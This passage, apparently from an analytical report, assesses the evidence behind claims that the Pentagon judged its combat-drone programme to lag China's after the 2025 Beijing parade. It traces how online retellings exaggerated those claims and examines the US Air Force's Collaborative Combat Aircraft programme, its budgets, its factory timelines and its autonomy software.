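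A test aircraft might also look different from the one on the truck. Defense-Aerospace describes a photograph, released in November 2025, of another Chinese drone, the CH-7, in flight. The CH-7's basic design has no tail, but the aircraft photographed had two outward-leaning fins. Temporary fins would help engineers who are still learning how an aircraft handles. If they added fins to Type A or Type B, someone could photograph it in flight without recognising it.

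## What did Washington conclude, and on what evidence?

Most of what the public knows about Washington's reaction to the parade comes from one New York Times article, *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano, published on 12 April 2026. The article reported that the display had caused alarm in the United States, that Pentagon officials had concluded that the American combat drone programme was lagging China's, and that officials had pushed American defence companies to "step up". American officials can see satellite images and intelligence reports that the public can't, so some of them may know whether Types A and B have ever flown.

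### Who stands behind each claim

The reporters attribute some of these claims to officials, none of whom they name, and give no source for others:

| Claim in the article | Source given |
|---|---|
| The parade immediately set off alarm in the United States | none |
| Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme lagged China's | three US defence and intelligence officials |
| Russia was thought to be ahead in building facilities that could produce advanced drones | the same three officials |
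| US officials pushed American companies to step up | none |
| The company Anduril started making similar drones three months early, as part of an effort to close the gap | one defence official |
| China is developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input | two US officials |
| China can produce autonomous weapons on a scale the Pentagon can't match | none |

Three sources are better than one, particularly when they come from both defence and intelligence. But all three may have read the same assessment or sat in the same meeting, in which case they amount to one piece of evidence. The two officials who described China's work on coordinated attacks may also be among the three. The three stayed anonymous because they did not have permission to speak publicly about military capabilities, so nobody else can question them.

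Some officials had a motive to emphasise a Chinese lead. The Pentagon had requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and warning that China was ahead would help justify that spending and press companies to work faster. But defence officials don't usually like to admit that their own department has fallen behind.

Some Pentagon officials probably did reach this conclusion, since the sources were in a good position to know. It is less certain that the Pentagon reached it as an institution, because the reporters don't cite a document or formal assessment.

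### Lagging in what?

The reporters don't explain how the American programme was behind or name any of the Chinese drones. The officials might have meant that China had more designs, drones closer to entering service, greater production capacity, or better software. The parade was good evidence only for the first, because it included four new types of jet drone.

The new designs, especially the two large tailless ones, are more likely to have surprised people than the naval flying wing at the front of the line-up, which probably caused little of the alarm. The Pentagon already described the GJ-11, on which the flying wing is based, as a stealthy combat drone, according to FlightGlobal.

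The officials may also have had evidence from outside the parade. Intelligence officials told the reporters that Chinese, American and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, weapons deals and military displays. A photograph of Type B on a truck would mean much more to an analyst who also had a satellite image of ten more outside a factory. So the parade might have prompted the alarm without supplying most of the evidence, and outsiders can't judge the quality of the rest.

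The reporters caution that "exactly which nation is furthest ahead is unclear," because many programmes are still in research and development and budgets are secret. This caution covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets for airstrikes, so it doesn't contradict the three officials, who were comparing combat drones. But it makes the article poor support for any claim that China is winning the whole AI arms race.

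Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who helped create Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI effort, told the reporters that secrecy could push countries into using untested weapons, "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us". Parading airframes without explaining them could easily have that effect.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had evidence that is easier to check. She analysed thousands of PLA procurement documents and found that China was building systems that mirrored American ones, including a network that would let a drone on one side of the world cue a strike from the other. A related page, CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), dates the documents to 2023 and 2024, before the parade. The documents are requests for proposals, which are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of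 what it has. The findings the reporters quote also concern networks rather than jets.

Neither government confirmed or denied the lag. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that China had proposed international frameworks for governing military AI. He also called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" toward its development. The Pentagon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

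### What officials said in public

In the week of the parade, General Schneider, the US Air Force's commander in the Pacific, said "we are not deterred", promised that the United States would "continue to stay ahead of the challenges", and said he was very optimistic that it had done so until then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

His confidence is only weak evidence against the later report of alarm. He and his colleagues discussed the parade before it took place, so they could not yet have studied the drones closely. He was also speaking about Chinese weapons in general. And a commander whose job includes deterring China would be very unlikely to say publicly that a parade had alarmed him.

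Dahm, the Mitchell Institute analyst, is not a government official, but he gave the magazine a more specific assessment. He thought it possible, "if not likely", that the PLA had limited numbers of the drones for testing, evaluation or training. He saw no sign that front-line units in the Eastern or Southern Theater Commands, which are responsible for Taiwan and the South China Sea, were using them widely. If he was right, the drones posed little immediate danger to American pilots in September 2025. But the American programme was also at an early stage, so it could still have been behind.

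The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors relations with China for Congress, published a staff bulletin on 16 September. *China Bulletin* (Ayres, Blaugher and colleagues, 2025) gave more prominence to China's nuclear-capable missiles than to its drones. Its only comment on the drones was that China had shown "new combat drones to help navigate mountainous terrain", which it listed among weapons that could support an invasion of Taiwan. That description seems odd for a jet the size of a J-10, so the staff may have had other drones in mind. They relied on newspaper reports for this comment, and the bulletin carries a disclaimer that the Commission does not necessarily share its staff's views.

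Two other official or semi-official accounts concentrated on politics, and their interpretations don't depend on how good the drones are. USCC's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) interpreted the foreign leaders' presence much as Dahm had. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, thought the parade marked a break with China's 40-year-old strategy of keeping a low profile while it grew stronger.

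### The Pentagon's own report on China

The most detailed public assessment is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, published in December 2025. It is sceptical about Chinese claims of autonomy. The report describes some of the claims Chinese exhibitors made about AI features at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as "aspirational", including those about future AI for loyal wingmen, and the rest as modest abilities for narrow uses.

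The department also found that Chinese uncrewed systems meant to use AI for navigation and coordination generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or provide extensive inputs. But it expected China's next generation of crewed fighters, which it thought would be operational by 2035, to be suitable for guiding uncrewed aircraft in combat.

The same report credits China with the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles and calls it the top producer of commercial ships. It ranks the United States ahead in large language models but says China has narrowed the gap. Its discussion of military aircraft and drones contains no such ranking, only a reference to "steady progress across a range of capabilities".

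The department's report isn't strong evidence against the newspaper's account, because it mostly covers 2024 and its pages on drones and AI don't discuss the parade. Officials could have agreed with all of it and still changed their minds about the American programme in September 2025. The report's description of human control also doesn't contradict the two officials who told the New York Times about coordinated attacks, because those officials were describing systems under development.

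Politics may also have affected the wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the report's language differed from that of recent editions, and the report's preface praises relations with China under President Trump. But the department also warned that China's military build-up had made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", so politeness is unlikely to be the main reason it didn't rank the two countries' combat drones.

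### Has anyone confirmed the conclusion?

Senior officers have become more outspoken about the danger from autonomous weapons. In September 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had to assume that their formations would be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). His warning is consistent with a worried Pentagon, but he didn't name a country or compare programmes.

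Officials have also admitted weaknesses in other areas. According to torre.news' *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026), CNN reported in September 2025 that the United States was trying to catch up in military drone production, citing Major General Curt Taylor, commander of the US Army's 1st Armored Division. That report concerned small, cheap drones, which American companies had struggled to make after years of concentrating on expensive equipment such as jets and tanks.

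In July 2026, a Pentagon official openly acknowledged a disadvantage in a field that recent conflicts had made strategically important, according to RT's *El ámbito crucial en el que Pentágono va a la zaga* (2026). RT is a Russian state broadcaster with an interest in publicizing American weaknesses, and its description fits small drones at least as well as uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters.

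None of these statements confirms that the American combat-drone programme was behind China's. An army can be short of cheap quadcopters while its air force has excellent wingman drones, or the other way round, because different companies build the two types from different parts and at very different prices.

### How retellings hardened the story

The first exaggeration is in the original New York Times article, which said the parade drones "could autonomously fly alongside fighter jets into battle" without attributing the claim to anyone. Chinese state media had said they could do this, but at the parade the drones only rode past on trucks. A reader who hadn't seen the parade might reasonably think China had demonstrated this ability.

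Other websites then summarised the article. OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction* copied its opening almost word for word, keeping the word "lagging" and the attribution to three officials. The headline on torre.news went further by describing the United States as "losing" an AI drone race to Russia as well as China. Unlike "lagging", which means being behind at the moment, "losing" also suggests how the race will end. The officials' comment about Russia was also much narrower, as it concerned facilities that could produce advanced drones.

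The same website, torre.news, made the drones sound more independent than the reporters had. Its summary begins by saying Moscow and Beijing have been developing combat aircraft that "identify and strike targets without human command". The reporters had used almost the same phrase, but for weapons that many nations were pursuing. The website applied it to Russia and China, then wrote that the new generation of drones was already "capable" of such attacks. It described the parade in the next paragraph, so anyone reading quickly would conclude that the drones on the trucks could choose and attack targets by themselves, which neither the officials nor the reporters had said.

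The website also left out the caution that it is unclear who leads. It added that the Jiutian, a large Chinese drone that releases smaller ones, had passed a test and could carry up to 100 drones. The original article mentions no test and says only that the aircraft could release "dozens".

Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development* made the conclusion sound more official. Three anonymous sources had attributed it to some Pentagon officials, but Harici presented it as a determination by the "US Department of War", the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The headline called it a Pentagon warning, though the Pentagon had not replied to the newspaper's questions. Harici also wrote that the Pentagon had finalised its assessment by analysing the parade, but the reporters had not described any such analysis.

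Harici also changed several smaller details in the same direction. It called Anduril's early start a "direct response" to the Chinese drones, although the defence official had only called it part of an effort to close the gap. It also gave the start as February instead of March and described the $13 billion request as a request for "additional" money. But it kept the caution that it is difficult to tell which country leads.

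All of these versions depend on the same article, and that article relies on the same three people for its central claim. Readers could easily mistake the versions for several separate reports that China has overtaken the United States.

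## Did the parade change American drone programmes?

The New York Times presented a new factory in Ohio as part of a "U.S. countermove" to the parade. The factory belongs to Anduril, a Californian start-up that builds one of the US Air Force's two CCA designs. Anduril had announced the factory in January 2025, and the Air Force had chosen the company's drone in April 2024. Production in Ohio began after the parade, in March 2026. Only departures from the plans already in place on 3 September 2025 can be effects of the parade.

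### The programme before the parade

The Air Force and two research agencies had spent about a decade testing software and experimental aircraft for such drones, according to the January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing paper *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. In one project, engineers put AI into three converted F-16s. By 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, assumed the service would want roughly 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 500 advanced fighters.

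In January 2024, the Air Force gave the first contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April it kept Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft for Increment 1, the programme's first batch. It planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. Kendall wanted more than 100 aircraft delivered or on order by 2029.

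American officials were already in a hurry before the parade. In late 2024, Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, who commanded a test wing, said Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had been very clear "that we are out of time", according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*.

In March 2025, the Air Force named its two prototype drone fighters YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The same month, Defense One (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had exempted the programme from an 8% shift of funds to other priorities. Ground tests of both prototypes were under way by May. On 27 August, one week before the parade, the Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's first flight (U.S. Air Force, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*).

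### The two aircraft

General Atomics, known for the Predator and Reaper drones, based the YFQ-42A on its experimental XQ-67A, which first flew in February 2024. The XQ-67A's engineers prioritised endurance over speed and agility. Janes reports that the YFQ-42A has been called Dark Merlin since February 2026.

Anduril's YFQ-44A, the Fury, is older than the CCA programme. TWZ's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown* traces it to the late 2010s, when a small company, Blue Force Technologies, was designing a drone to play the enemy in pilot training. Anduril bought the company in 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, Anduril says it went from a "clean-sheet design" to a first flight in 556 days. The flight was on 31 October 2025, so the count starts on 23 April 2024, around the time the Air Force picked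 Anduril, and excludes the years of work at Blue Force.

The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* (2026) estimates that the Fury is 6.1 m long, with a wingspan of 5.2 m and a top speed just below the speed of sound. That would make it about a third as long as China's Type B.

Anduril designed its combat drone to be easy to build. Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) describes a drone with aluminium parts instead of titanium ones, composites made with methods borrowed from pleasure-boat makers, and a business-jet engine chosen because suppliers and mechanics already know it. The company says 94% of the components are commercially available. Jason Levin, who runs its air-combat engineering, argued in Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) that buying from several suppliers keeps prices down and would let the company build hundreds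 of the drones if the Air Force wanted them.

### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

A CCA needs two kinds of software. Flight-control software keeps it stable and moves the control surfaces. Mission autonomy software determines how to carry out a task, such as where to fly and how to adjust when the pilot changes the plan. The Air Force buys mission autonomy software under separate contracts, an arrangement it calls "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

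The Air Force contracts for mission software separately from the aircraft mainly because software improves much faster. If the airframe's maker also controlled the software, the Air Force would have to buy every upgrade from that company at its price. With separate contracts, it can replace disappointing software and keep the aircraft, or use the same good software on both designs. This only works if all the software can exchange data with every aircraft in the same way, so the Air Force wrote and owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

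Both companies tested this in February 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a YFQ-42A flight using Collins Aerospace software. Later that month, a YFQ-44A switched in mid-air between Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's rival program, Hivemind. According to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), Hivemind's tests included mid-flight changes to the mission and some "initial operational behaviors". These flights are good evidence that the software is interchangeable, but much weaker evidence that any of it is ready for combat.

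In June 2026, the Air Force made six companies eligible for software orders over six years. It funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month contests. It plans to pick a main software supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews a useful combat capability.

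The parade isn't the reason for this arrangement. Before the parade, a House committee had asked for a briefing on common software standards for CCAs while working on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. Breaking Defense (2025) also describes a separate effort to develop the autonomy software. It had previously reported that Shield AI and RTX, which owns Collins, had advanced in that effort.

### What happened after the parade

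The right-hand column gives the plan, as far as it was public, before 3 September 2025.

| Date | Event | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | the YFQ-44A flew for the first time | Anduril said in August that flight tests would begin "soon" |
| by February 2026 | the Air Force picked nine companies for early work on Increment 2 | preliminary work had started, with more than 20 companies in view |
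| 23 March 2026 | Anduril announced the start of Fury production in Ohio | July 2026 |
| 17 June 2026 | the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production | a decision by the end of September 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | Anduril finished the first Ohio-built Fury | production to begin that month |
| reported in September 2026 | the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s | flying with crewed fighters was the programme's purpose; no date known |
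| reported in October 2026 | General Atomics brought in another company to help build its drone | none known |

The first flight of Anduril's YFQ-44A is the easiest development to rule out as a response to the parade. The aircraft had been in ground tests since the spring. On 22 September 2025, less than three weeks after the parade, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said he expected the flight in October, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A CCA to conduct flight tests by October, confirms USAF* (2025).

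The Air Force said it had awarded the June contracts four months ahead of schedule. But in April 2024 it had promised a decision at some point in fiscal 2026, so the award on 17 June 2026 was early only relative to the end of that fiscal year, by three and a half months. The Air Force also chose both designs, though it had left itself the option of buying only one.

The later events follow from the contracts and the test programme. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, notes that Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed-uncrewed teaming. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*, links General Atomics' new partnership with Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to surging Air Force demand over the next six years. Whether the parade influenced that demand is a separate question.

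Neither drone was in regular service by the end of July. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, describes units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that were still using test aircraft to work out how to load weapons, maintain the aircraft and run operations.

### How early was the Ohio factory?

The early start of production at the factory, Arsenal-1, is the strongest candidate for an effect of the parade, because the New York Times' unnamed defence official connected it with China. Anduril announced the project on 16 January 2025 and said production would begin in July 2026. Production began about three months early.

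But the company had already brought the date forward once. According to Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*, Anduril said production would begin in the second quarter of 2026. The March start came nine days before that quarter began. Anduril made this statement after the summer of 2025, so the parade might have influenced the new date, but construction might equally have been moving faster than the company had expected.

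Anduril had kept the factory simple so that it could open quickly, as soon as it had a building, trained workers and parts. Reporters who visited in March found about 22 workstations in a largely empty hall, with no robots and hardly any fixed machinery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Around 30 workers were to build the first aircraft after training at the company's sites in California.

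The company also had a commercial reason to hurry. It was competing with General Atomics for a production contract that the Air Force had to award by the end of September, and a working factory would make its bid more convincing. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* reports that the production line opened well before the Air Force's decision. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* puts the planned investment at $910.5 million. Ohio contributed a large tax break, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026).

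The first aircraft took 126 days and left the line on 27 July. IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* describes this as meeting the timetable from January 2025, so the early start made less difference to the first delivery than it might seem.

Anduril says the line can build up to 150 aircraft a year. In March, it aimed first for 50 a year and hoped to reach 150 in the longer term if it hired more workers and added shifts. The first Fury took 126 days to pass through 22 stations, an average of almost six days at each. At that pace, a full line, with one aircraft at every station, would finish roughly 64 a year. To reach 150, each aircraft could spend only about two and a half days at each station. The first aircraft usually takes the longest to build, so 150 a year is possible, but one aircraft in July is not much evidence for it.

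Orders limit production more than factory space does. The Air Force plans to buy a little over 150 CCAs from the two companies combined by the end of the decade, and the Ohio factory could build nearly that many in a year at full speed. General Atomics told Defense One in March 2025 that it had the space for mass production but was waiting for more funding before finishing the production lines.

### More aircraft and more money

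The planned first batch did grow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reports that General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said on 17 March 2026 that the Air Force was reconsidering how many CCAs to build and how fast. By 29 April, the service had told Congress that it planned to buy more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026). The old figure was more than 100 by 2029. The longer period may account for part of the increase. The old plan amounted to about 20 aircraft a year, so another year would add about 20 and leave about 30 unexplained. The long-term goal of roughly 1,000 has not changed since 2023.

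Kendall hoped that each CCA would cost about a third as much as an F-35, or $30 million at most. In March 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the service was doing better than that, but he didn't give a price. The Air Force disclosed neither the cost nor the size of the June orders, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. An estimate of $4.5 billion for 150 aircraft, in Shephard's *June drone digest* (2026), is based on Kendall's target, at $30 million each, so it isn't independent evidence of the price.

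The budget is a better test than the delivery dates, because the Air Force had published a five-year spending plan long before the parade. The plan was part of its fiscal 2025 budget:

| Fiscal year | Planned in the 2025 budget | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $557 million | $712 million provided | +28% |
| 2026 | $495 million | $804 million requested | +63% |
| 2027 | $1,655 million | about $2,367 million requested | +43% |

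The programme's funding was already well above plan before the parade. Most of the 2026 money, $678 million, came from the tax and spending act that Congress passed in July 2025. The Air Force sent its 2027 request to Congress in April 2026, seven months after the parade. That request is almost three times the one for 2026, but the old plan already had spending more than tripling in 2027 and rising above $3 billion in 2028, so the increase need not be a reaction to the parade.

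The comparison is imperfect because the five-year plan covers research and development, while the 2027 request also includes $996.5 million to buy aircraft. Research money alone, at $1.37 billion, is below the plan. The official totals also differ. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) gives about $2.37 billion, which omits $150 million for early purchases toward 2028. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* gives $2.7 billion, which is 63% above the old plan and would match the previous year's overshoot.

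Congress had an earlier chance to react when it settled the 2026 budget after the parade, and it raised the programme's funding modestly above the Air Force's request. Defense Daily reports that the programme got $677 million from the July act and $151 million in ordinary funds, a total about 3% above the request. Army Recognition's figure of $891 million would make the increase 11%.

The extra money for CCAs in 2027 was also part of an unusually large budget request. The Air Force and Space Force together asked for 38% more than in 2026, and the Air Force wanted an additional $3 billion to speed up the F-47, its next crewed fighter. CCAs would probably have gained something from an increase of that size whatever China had shown at the parade.

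### Has any official cited the parade?

An unnamed official cited by The New York Times is the only known source who comes close to linking a specific American step to the parade, but the official spoke of a gap with China rather than the parade itself.

The Congressional Research Service updated its paper on 28 November 2025, almost three months after the parade. Jennifer DiMascio, who wrote it, added the first flights from that summer and autumn and the new funding. As in January, she attributed the need for CCAs to China's long-range missiles and air defences. She mentioned neither the parade nor China's combat drones.

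When the Air Force announced the June 2026 contracts, Meink said they would help it "stay ahead of the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for China. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, talked about generating "mass", which means having many aircraft in a fight. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders outline readiness, modernization priorities in FY27 budget testimony* reports that he told Congress much the same that spring and added that CCAs would complicate an enemy's targeting. He had made both points in 2023, when he commanded the Air Force in the Pacific.

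This silence is only moderate evidence that the parade had no effect. Officials who had been citing China for years had no need to mention a parade, and they may have discussed the drones in classified briefings. But if the parade had changed their reasons for wanting CCAs, the reasons they gave in public would probably have changed at least a little, and they hardly did.

### Ukraine, Iran and the administration

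Other events could account for the same changes. Reuters attributed the American military's growing interest in uncrewed aircraft to battlefield successes in Ukraine and Iran, without mentioning China's drones. The full-scale war in Ukraine began in 2022, before the Air Force chose its CCA designs, so it could have influenced that choice. The war is an imperfect explanation for jets like the Fury, because most of the drones used in it are small and cheap, but the general lesson that a force needs many expendable aircraft still applies.

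The Iran war came too late to explain much of the decision to start production in Ohio. When American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026, Anduril had already built the hall and trained the workers, and production began only weeks later. The war could have influenced the Air Force's decision that spring to buy more aircraft. Axios reported that the use of munitions in Iran added urgency to Anduril's project. That urgency applies most directly to the Barracuda cruise missile, which the company also plans to build at the factory.

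The Trump administration had been pushing in the same direction since early 2025. Hegseth's exemption, the July spending act and the White House's plan to "aggressively adopt" AI in the armed forces all came before the parade. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists that plan among the pressures on the Pentagon, along with Ukraine, the Middle East and China's military build-up. In January 2026, Hegseth told every branch to "accelerate like hell" in adopting AI. Defense One also links Anduril's factory to the administration's wish for defence companies to invest in American manufacturing.

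### What is left for the parade to explain

The CCA programme, its two aircraft, its software arrangement, the site of the Ohio factory and the year of the production decision were all settled or well under way before the parade. The parade could explain only the three months gained in Ohio, the few months gained on the contracts, perhaps 30 to 50 additional aircraft, and some of the money for 2027.

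The parade may have contributed to any of these. The larger order is the most likely case, because officials reconsidered it in the months after they saw the Chinese drones, and because a worried government can quickly change the number of aircraft it orders. But the Iran war and a huge budget increase came in the same months, and no public evidence separates their effects from the parade's. Anduril's wish to win the contract is enough to explain the early start at the Ohio factory, though the defence official may still have been right that the Pentagon welcomed or even encouraged it as a way of catching up.

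A stronger sign of influence would be a change in the kind of drone the Air Force wants. The Fury resembles the small Chinese wingman drones more than it resembles Type A or Type B, and the June contracts do not provide for an uncrewed jet the size of a fighter. Increment 2, the second batch, might produce something closer to one. But the Congressional Research Service had already written in January 2025 that this batch could be more complicated and include stealth technology, so even a large stealthy American drone would not necessarily be a response to the ones shown in Beijing.

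## Is China ahead of the United States in combat drones?

China has publicly shown more kinds of combat drone than the United States, including large stealthy ones with no known American counterpart. But American forces have much more experience of air combat, and American companies probably make better fighter engines. Anyone who calls one country "ahead" may have only one of these comparisons in mind, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

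| Comparison | Who seems to be ahead | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of airframes | China | strong |
| Large stealthy combat drones | China | strong for known programmes, none for secret ones |
| Stealthy jet combat drones in units | China, because of the GJ-11 | moderate; numbers unknown |
| Autonomy software | no verdict possible | the US has shown more on full-size jets |
| Engines | United States | fair for fighter engines, weak for drones |
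| Production capacity | China, in potential | strong for industry as a whole, weak for jet drones |
| Training and combat experience | United States | strong, but neither side has fought with wingman jets |

### Variety

Besides the GJ-11 and FH-97A drones shown at the parade, China is flight-testing two very large stealthy flying wings. One is as big as the American B-2 bomber, according to Altman (2026), in *How China’s Stealth Technology Stacks Up*. The Chinese air force has not acknowledged either. Frank Kendall, the former US Air Force secretary, told Altman that he was "a little mystified" about their purpose, though he thought reconnaissance and perhaps some strike missions were possible.

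The American list is shorter. It includes Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, the Kratos Valkyrie and the two CCAs that the Air Force has ordered. Boeing's Australian branch also makes a wingman drone, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Newdick compares the FH-97A with most of these aircraft, and all of them are closer to China's small wingman drones than to Type B.

China leads in the variety of its combat drones, but a count of designs exaggerates that lead. The FH-97 mock-up of 2021 had an air intake on top and a weapons bay suited to ground attack. A year later, the FH-97A had intakes on its sides, and its designers presented it as better for air combat. The aircraft at Zhuhai in 2026 looks more like the first version. Newdick suggests that the company may have wanted a cheaper or simpler aircraft. A count would treat these as three drones, but they may all belong to one programme whose plans kept changing.

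Keeping many types of drone in service is also expensive, because each type needs its own spare parts and trained mechanics. Variety is more useful during development, when the PLA can turn to other designs if one fails.

### The large drones that America dropped

TWZ describes "an apparent fast-growing gap" between China and the United States in two types of large stealthy combat drones: uncrewed fighters like Type B, and flying wings like the GJ-11, which trade speed for range and payload. The US military is not publicly known to be developing either type.

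American companies were early leaders in this field. Boeing built the X-45, but the Air Force had little interest in it, according to TWZ. Northrop Grumman built the X-47B for the Navy. In 2013 the Navy landed one on an aircraft carrier, 13 years before the GJ-21's publicised landing on the *Sichuan*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *China just showed off rare footage of its GJ-11 stealth combat drone* that the GJ-11 looks much like the cancelled X-47B.

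The Navy then decided that its carrier drone should be a tanker to refuel crewed fighters in the air. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, blames naval culture. In *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, Scharre (2026) points out that every drone on a crowded deck takes the place of a crewed fighter. He argues that the Navy gave up range and striking power to save pilots' jobs. That may be part of the explanation, but the Navy also had a practical reason, because a tanker extends the range of the fighters already on board.

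This history suggests that the United States is behind in current programmes more than in basic know-how. Its engineers solved some of the hardest problems long ago. But turning that knowledge into a modern aircraft would still take years, and some of those engineers have presumably moved on.

The United States might also have such a drone in secret. Boeing and Lockheed Martin secretly built the experimental aircraft that led to the Air Force's next crewed fighter, the F-47, so the lack of a public programme is only moderate evidence that no such drone exists. China may be hiding aircraft as well.

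Kendall ran the Air Force until January 2025, so he would have known about its secret aircraft. He told Altman that the United States has "more sophisticated technology" in general and is probably ahead in sensors, in connecting its systems and in features that help aircraft survive. His view is weaker evidence about China, since he said he had seen no intelligence for a couple of years. He was also answering a question about crewed fighters, and he has some stake in the CCA programme's reputation because he helped launch it.

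### A few large drones or many small ones?

The United States may be right not to copy Type B. Inside Unmanned Systems says the American preference for cheap drones that companies can build quickly "seems wise", because the Pentagon has struggled to afford enough aircraft.

A budget of $900 million would buy 30 wingman drones at $30 million each, Kendall's upper limit for a CCA, or ten large drones at $90 million each, roughly the price of an F-35. The real price of Type B is unknown. If each small drone carries two missiles and each large one carries six, both fleets start with 60 missiles. If the enemy shoots down five drones from either fleet, the small drones still have 50 missiles, while the large ones have 30. The small drones keep their advantage as long as the enemy shoots down fewer than three times as many of them.

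It might manage that, because a bigger and more expensive drone can be faster and stealthier. The example also assumes that both types can reach the battle. Chinese bases are less than 200 km from Taiwan, while the American island of Guam is about 2,700 km away. Small drones flying from Guam would need tankers or a base closer to the fighting. Kendall said tankers have to come within a few hundred miles of where the fighters are going, and that China has developed very long-range missiles that threaten the tankers.

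The United States has the greater need for long-range drones, but China is the one building them publicly. Inside Unmanned Systems predicts that large drones will outrange the crewed J-20, and acknowledges that cheap aircraft may be unable to perform a minority of missions. It also says small drones could counter large ones by spreading over a wide area, where they can detect a stealthy intruder from several directions and draw its missiles away from crewed aircraft.

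For most missions, the argument for many small drones seems stronger. But that doesn't mean the United States is ahead, because China is developing both kinds and probably has the money and factories to produce both.

### Aircraft in units

China's best claim to a lead in combat drones already in service is the GJ-11, which its air force says is in use. The United States has not acknowledged having a stealthy combat drone in regular service, and its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are still with test units. Type A and Type B don't strengthen China's claim, because there is no public evidence that ordinary units fly them.

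The size of the lead depends on how many combat drones China has, which it hasn't published. A unit with four GJ-11s could film them beside a J-20 and carry out a live-fire strike, but a unit that small would matter little in a war. Some of China's combat drones may also be at a stage between testing and full service. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon called the WZ-9, a large Chinese surveillance drone, "semi-operational" after a deployment to the South China Sea, according to FlightGlobal.

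Aita expects China to increase its lead. He argues that the United States refines its drones cautiously, while China puts rapidly building more drones ahead of quality so that it can win control of nearby airspace early in a war. He accepts that China may need time to match American technical standards, but thinks having more drones sooner could still give it an advantage in the first phase of a war.

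That strategy is plausible, but part of his evidence now looks weaker. He suggested in September 2025 that China's small stealthy drone was closer to deployment than the American YFQ-42A. Of the two, only the YFQ-42A has a known production order. China may have moved faster with the GJ-12, but it hasn't released the information needed to check.

### Autonomy software

The United States has publicly demonstrated more autonomy in full-size jets than China has. An AI pilot has flown a modified F-16 against a crewed one, and a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has switched between two companies' mission software in flight. The closest publicly known Chinese equivalent is a mock dogfight between two small drones. This doesn't prove that American software is better, since the PLA has less reason to publicise its tests.

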